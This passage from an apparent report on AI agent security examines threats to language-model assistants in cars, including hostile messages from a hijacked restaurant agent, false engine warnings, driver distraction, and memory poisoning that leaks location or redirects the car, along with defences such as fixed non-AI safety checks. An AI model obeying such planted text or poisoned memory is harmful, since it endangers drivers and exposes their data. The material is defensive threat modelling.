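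Finally, most agents cannot directly injure anyone, though exceptions include agents that control medical equipment or industrial machines, and some assistants inside cars. An agent that handles mail and spreadsheets can still cause expensive and distressing harm. But the risk of physical injury, such as from a brake failure on a highway, is the strongest reason for putting hijacking first in cars. Most office agents don't pose that risk, so data theft should rank higher for them than it does for cars.

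### AI assistants inside cars

BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz have put language-model assistants into their cars. *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* reports that such assistants can already operate windows, lighting and climate controls, use navigation and booking services, and learn a driver's preferences. They may also exchange messages with other companies' agents. The protocol Google designed for this verifies which agent sent a message but not whether its content is safe, so a restaurant's hijacked booking agent could send hostile text to the car.

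An attacker can endanger a driver without controlling the brakes. The study's examples include a false warning that the engine is about to fail and an assistant that bombards the driver with questions on a motorway. It cites research showing that a driver's attention can take up to 27 seconds to recover after a voice interaction. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 800 metres in that time. An attacker could also use the assistant to steal data, for example by planting a memory that makes it send out the car's location whenever the weather is hot.

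Approval requests are a poor defence while someone is driving. A driver has little attention to spare and may agree to something that would look suspicious at a desk, and the request is itself a distraction. A carmaker could postpone risky requests until the car is parked, but that would not help with anything the assistant has to do during the drive.

Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, consider agents that help to decide how a car drives. They rated 15 threats from 1 to 4 on how much they affect safety, how hard they are to detect, how long they last and how far they distort the user's goals, giving each threat a total between 4 and 16. In a car with a human driver and a limited agent, every threat scores between 4 and 7, the lowest band. When the car drives itself, every threat becomes more serious, and several reach the high or critical bands. The scores are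 judgements, not measurements, but the rise is convincing because no driver is there to ignore a bad suggestion.

Eslami and Yu propose a design that resembles both a car's gateway and CaMeL. A personal agent talks to the passenger to work out what they want, and a separate agent turns that into proposed manoeuvres. Neither agent can command the steering or brakes. A safety check that contains no AI tests each proposal against fixed rules on matters such as collision distance, acceleration and traffic law. It can approve the proposal, send it back or substitute a more cautious one.

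By contrast, *From Intent to Action* (2026) tests how well language models decide whether to authorise a safety-sensitive vehicle command. Such tests help in choosing a model, but hostile text can still mislead a model that makes this decision. Where a mistake could kill someone, the fixed check should come first and the model's judgement should only add to it.

Even a reliable safety check won't stop every attack. It can reject a dangerous turn, but Eslami and Yu warn that it will approve a plan that is physically safe and still wrong. An attacker who had altered the personal agent's memory could have the car drive carefully to an address the passenger never chose. The carmaker would therefore also have to control what the agent can save in its memory, and require the passenger to confirm the destination before the car sets off.
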